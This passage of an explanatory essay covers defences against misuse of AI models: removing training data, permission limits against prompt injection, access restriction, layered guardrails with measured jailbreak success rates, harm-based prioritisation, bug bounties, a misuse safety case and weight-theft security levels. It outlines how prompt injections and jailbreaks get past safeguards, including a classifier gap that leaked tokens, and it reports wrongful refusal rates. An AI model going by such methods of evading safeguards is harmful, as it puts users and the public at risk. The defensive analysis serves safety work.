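The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

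The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. K3 was already capable, since NIST, the US standards institute, found it better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in that field as of June 2026. Removing documents may have had less effect on hacking than on biology because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase, while the biology test requires specialised knowledge.

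The benefit shrinks further because a hacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could download another open model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts seem to have done ordinary programmers little harm, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't help against prompt injection, which misuses abilities that the user wants the agent to have. Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*).

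Permission limits are designed to contain the damage when an attacker fools the model. A separate program tracks what the agent has read and restricts what the agent can do next. After the agent opens a stranger's email, for instance, the program might let it write a summary but not send anything to a new address. An injected instruction to send private data there then fails, however persuasive it is. Closing every way to send data out would have stopped both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent without making the agent any harder to fool.

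*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) argues for this approach, which security researchers call information-flow control. It aims to make forbidden data flows impossible, whereas a filter only makes them less likely. The paper cites a survey in which the best guardrails still let through 15–30% of jailbreaks, even after their vendors had tuned them to the tests. An earlier form of information-flow control for language models required developers to redesign and retrain the models, but the paper proposes a form that works with existing ones.

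Somebody still has to decide which actions to allow. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones, and that a finite list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones. A defender can get around this by accepting that some harmless actions will be blocked, for example by allowing only a short list of actions. An agent that can only read a calendar and draft replies cannot transfer money, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

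Reducing the attack surface makes an agent less useful. A company that wants an agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices has to let it act on text from outside. The company could require a person to approve each payment, but someone who approves dozens a day may stop checking them. Permission limits also don't prevent every harm, since a prompt injection could still make the agent write a false summary.

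### Limiting who gets the model

A developer can also restrict access to its most dangerous models. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can try the attack vectors, though the vectors themselves remain. For outsiders, getting access becomes another step that every attack shares. If it takes 40 hours to set up a convincing fake laboratory and get approval, every attack on the restricted model takes them 40 hours longer, including attacks nobody has discovered yet.

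An approved organisation's employees can skip that step, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords. The easiest way in may then be through the approved organisation with the weakest account security. A developer that approves more organisations helps more legitimate researchers but also gives attackers more of these ways in. If it approves only a few, independent researchers will probably find it harder to get access than well-known institutions with equally good reasons.

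Restriction, like safeguards on hosted models, loses much of its value once an open model has the same abilities, so it works best for abilities that are new and rare.

### How much another layer adds

A developer can combine these measures so that an attack has to get past several of them. Suppose three measures each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third measures stop no additional attacks.

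A layer's value depends on how many attacks it stops among those the other layers miss. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone, and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But if the second layer misses half of what got past the first, and the third misses half of what remains, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured this overlap with 300 harmful requests, giving an attacking model ten attempts at each. They compared two defences that alter the prompt. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.

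On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the attacker got past the self-reminder on 60.3% of all requests, but on 73% of the requests where it got past spotlighting. If the two defences had failed independently, these rates would have been about the same. The self-reminder would therefore have stopped only about 27% of the attacks that spotlighting missed, and perhaps fewer if the attacker had been working against both defences at once.

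Even 73% understates the overlap, because each attack's outcome depends partly on chance. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on a sample of requests, changing only the random seed, about a quarter of the outcomes changed. At that rate, two runs against the same defence would share only about 78% of their failures, so these two defences came fairly close to failing on the same requests.

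Checking the answer helped much more than adding a second prompt defence. When the attacker had one fixed prompt per request, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks on Qwen, and both prompt defences together let through 18.3%. Having the model also reread its own answer in a new context reduced this to 9.7%. The next table shows the results for ten attempts. Its refusal figures come from harmless questions that Bayoumi and colleagues chose because they sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

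| Defence | Attacks succeeding, Qwen | Attacks succeeding, Llama | Harmless questions refused, Qwen | Harmless questions refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 60.3% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 56.7% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Both, plus a check on the answer | 45.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

Even with three layers, attacks on Qwen still succeeded on 45% of requests. On Llama, a small model from Meta, the full set of layers did only slightly better than the self-reminder alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The check on the answer depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own words, which may vary a lot between models. But the check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so a developer might get a better trade-off between blocking attacks and avoiding wrongful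 refusals by keeping it and dropping one of the prompt defences.

Anthropic's results also support combining layers that use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

A two-stage system designed to save money doesn't work like a stack of layers, because an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. In Anthropic's system, the larger classifier checks only the conversations that the probe sends to it. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 19% would get through, compared with 10% for either alone. Anthropic compensates by making the probe oversensitive. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, roughly 110 times as much as the system finally refuses.

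Bayoumi and colleagues first used such a gate, applying their defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers removed the gate.

Attackers can also target the connections between layers. In the test of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier flagged the harmful answers, but users could still receive up to 128 more tokens afterward.

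### Can any fixed set of guardrails stop every attack?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that none can. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

For any number *n*, some forbidden prompts can be output only by programs longer than *n* bits, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less. Yet once *n* is large enough, a checker cannot prove this about any particular prompt. If it could, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a proven case, then output that prompt. Besides a fixed set of instructions, this program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*, so for large enough *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. It would then output a prompt that the checker had proved no program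 that short could output, which is a contradiction.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a classifier can block a prompt without computing that. A system that refuses every prompt would stop every jailbreak, so a valid theorem of this kind has to require that the system also answers harmless requests. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* includes such a requirement, but its theorem is about programs, not prompts.

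Vassilev's conclusion may well still be true of any useful chatbot, since experts keep finding jailbreaks. Even so, defenders can do a lot. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that work, and he recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, the process that Majumdar and Chavan analyse. The proof also doesn't limit how much effort an attack might take, so the easiest remaining jailbreak could take ten minutes or ten years. And some measures in this section work without recognising harmful prompts; for example, no prompt can make an agent pay a bill if it has no way to send money.

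## Should the worst harm come before the easiest attack?

So far the chatbot's attack vectors have differed only in how long they take to exploit, but they can also differ in what the attacker gets. Some defenders therefore rank weaknesses by the harm that exploiting them would cause, even if that means leaving an easy attack open.

Suppose a chatbot has two attack vectors. One takes an hour and produces a rude answer, and the other takes 30 hours and produces serious help towards a weapon. A defender who always works on the weakest point would put 29 units of effort into preventing rudeness before working on the weapon vector. None of that effort would slow down somebody who wants a weapon. A defender who ranks by harm would start with the weapon vector.

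The order can change if the weapon is unlikely enough. Suppose people get 10,000 rude answers a year, each doing one unit of harm. One person a year spends the 30 hours, and a successful weapon would do 100 million units of harm. If the chatbot's help raises that person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 100,000 units, ten times the harm from rude answers. If the increase is only 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 1,000 units and the rude answers should come first. Nobody can measure such a small probability accurately, so the ranking relies heavily on expert judgement. A defender might still put the weapon first, since a company that underestimates rudeness can correct the mistake later.

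A defender who ranks attacks by harm still needs levelling. If three routes lead to the same help with a weapon and take 30, 40 and 60 hours, the attacker will prefer the quickest. The defender can use harm to choose which goals to block, then harden the routes to each goal that take the attacker the least effort.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Several methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorism combine harm and likelihood in one formula:

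risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that formulas like this one can be a poor guide to spending. Threat is the chance that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. One problem is that these terms can depend on one another. For example, hardening one target can make an attack on another more likely.

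Suppose criminals attack a company once a year and can choose between two attacks that pay them equally well. Attack A succeeds 60% of the time and does 50 units of damage. Attack B succeeds 50% of the time and does 100. The criminals always choose A because it succeeds more often. Under the formula, the risk from A is therefore 1 × 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the risk from B is zero. Hardening the company against either attack reduces that attack's chance of success to 10%.

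| Defender hardens | Expected damage if criminals keep using A | Expected damage if they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| A only | 5 | 50 |
| B only | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 5 | 5 to 10 |

A defender who trusts the formula will harden A and make things worse. If there is money for only one repair, it would be better to leave A alone. If there is money for both, the defender should start with B, which nobody is using yet.

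SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox recommends an alternative in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The Stackelberg games for air marshals use the same reasoning.

The objection is most serious when the routes suit the same attacker. A thief who can no longer get help with scam messages might well ask for help with hacking. People who enjoy making a chatbot swear are unlikely to turn to biological weapons when it stops swearing, so the formula is safer for comparing those two harms.

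### How AI developers choose what to protect

Anthropic ranked threats by harm when it strengthened its safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, but could not rule it out.

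Experts told Anthropic that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. An attacker would therefore need the model's help repeatedly over a long period, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It was less worried about jailbreaks that reveal only easily found information, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or that make the model much less capable. At first, its real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons.

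OpenAI's bounties have a similar focus. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The next month, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got answers to all ten questions without triggering moderation, but only $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts to get the same answers.

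OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may learn little of what they find.

The obvious criticism is that such narrow protection does little to prevent other harms. For example, the model that the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took only minutes to jailbreak for other harms. Each instance of those harms may be smaller, but they can be far more common. Payment fraud cost about £1.28 billion in Britain alone in 2025, though AI was presumably involved in only part of it.

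Anthropic replies, in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, that it started with biological weapons because it believed they accounted for "the vast majority of the risk". Wider coverage would also block more legitimate requests, since classifiers block some in every subject they cover. This is a good argument for starting narrowly, but it gets weaker as models become more capable in other fields. By 2026 Anthropic had strong classifiers for hacking too. They cover ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, for instance, but not fraud that involves no hacking.

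### Ranking individual jailbreaks

Harm-first ranking can also help a developer decide which reported jailbreak to fix first. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US export-control order that followed a report from Amazon researchers. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the demonstration code.

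This jailbreak deserved a low priority based on what an attacker would gain from it. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the classifier would interrupt more harmless coding. The government's concern evidently influenced the decision more than the estimated harm did.

To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores for four things:

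- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily attackers can find the technique.

The last two reflect how much effort an attack takes, so the scale doesn't rank by harm alone. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0, however easy it is. Anthropic can raise the final rating above the calculated one, for example if a repair will take a long time, but can't set it below.

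A jailbreak can become less severe even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects it. Developers therefore need to repeat their rankings as rival models improve.

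### A safety case for misuse

A developer that puts the worst harms first still has to decide when its safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

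The developer gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get them answered. When it would normally ban a tester's account, it instead adds to that tester's time a separate team's estimate of how long a real attacker would need to get a new account.

The hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. In the test, it retrains them after every three answered requests too, because its experts think a novice could not use more than three answers a day. Without this extra retraining, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily update.

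The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The added risk is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model.

Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. A novice who makes *Q* requests per day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to make the same progress.

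This simplified example uses invented numbers. Ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and a success does 1,000 units of harm. Finding a working jailbreak takes each of them one day. In the last row, the developer also bans them after every five days of use, and they need two and a half days to get a new account.

| Situation | Days of useful work with the model | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the model |
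|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1% | 100 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 100 | 5% | 500 | 400 |
| Each jailbreak lasts a week | 87.5 | 4.3% | 430 | 330 |
| Each jailbreak lasts a day | 50 | 2% | 200 | 100 |
| Each lasts a day, with bans | 40 | 1.5% | 150 | 50 |

How much patching helps depends on how long a jailbreak lasts compared with how long the next one takes to find. Daily patching removes three-quarters of the added risk, but weekly patching removes less than a fifth. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, which is slower than the safety case assumes. Slower patching can be enough if jailbreaks are hard to find. If each took a week to find, weekly patching would also leave the attacker only 50 useful days.

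The patches also have to stop variants of known jailbreaks. If an attacker could adapt yesterday's jailbreak in one hour of an eight-hour day, daily patching would still leave the attacker about 89 useful days.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Several would be hard to make cautious enough. One is that there are a fixed number of independent attempts per year, although a widely shared jailbreak might encourage more people to try. Another is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. The whole case depends on experts being right that the AI could make only novices much more dangerous, and on the red team being more skilled than those novices.

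Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attempts take a long time. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month can therefore respond in time. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open question, so their method suits a long weapons project better than a quick cyberattack.

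### When one theft is final

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers, bans and patches don't apply. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should stop.

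| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another. Excellent software security doesn't protect the weights if an employee accepts a bribe or a less secure copy exists elsewhere. But a defender need not close all 38 attack vectors at once. Eight are probably feasible only for states, so a company defending against criminals can leave those until later.

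A defender who looks only at the full cost of developing an attack will underestimate an attacker who already has one. Developing a new way into a common web browser may be expensive, but a state that already has one can reuse it at very little cost.

Anthropic's 2025 security standard covers criminals, terrorists and many insiders, but excludes states that specifically target the company. The reasoning is again based on harm, since Anthropic expects tests to confirm that the model would not make those states much more dangerous. This reasoning becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's plans for more capable models included protection against states, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seemed on track to provide it in time.

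In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require government help. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. It also describes a reported breach that April, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but RAND lists suppliers among the routes to the weights too.

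According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data centre operators, are helping to develop a roadmap and a standard for the highest security level. Even if model weights were secure, a thief could still steal the techniques behind advanced models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 vectors for stealing these techniques, some of which a person could explain in a brief conversation.

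Waiting for attacks to reveal the weakest point makes little sense for model weights. Böhme and Moore's defender could tolerate losing some rounds, but a developer can never take back a stolen copy of the weights, any more than a published one. What it learns from the theft can protect only later models. RAND reports that by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. The developer might not learn much from a theft, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. Some of the strongest protections also take years to build.

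Developers can still learn from simulated attacks and from thefts that they interrupt. Anthropic makes interruption more likely by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte. The limit slows any theft over the network, however the thief got in, and gives the developer time to notice before the copy is complete.
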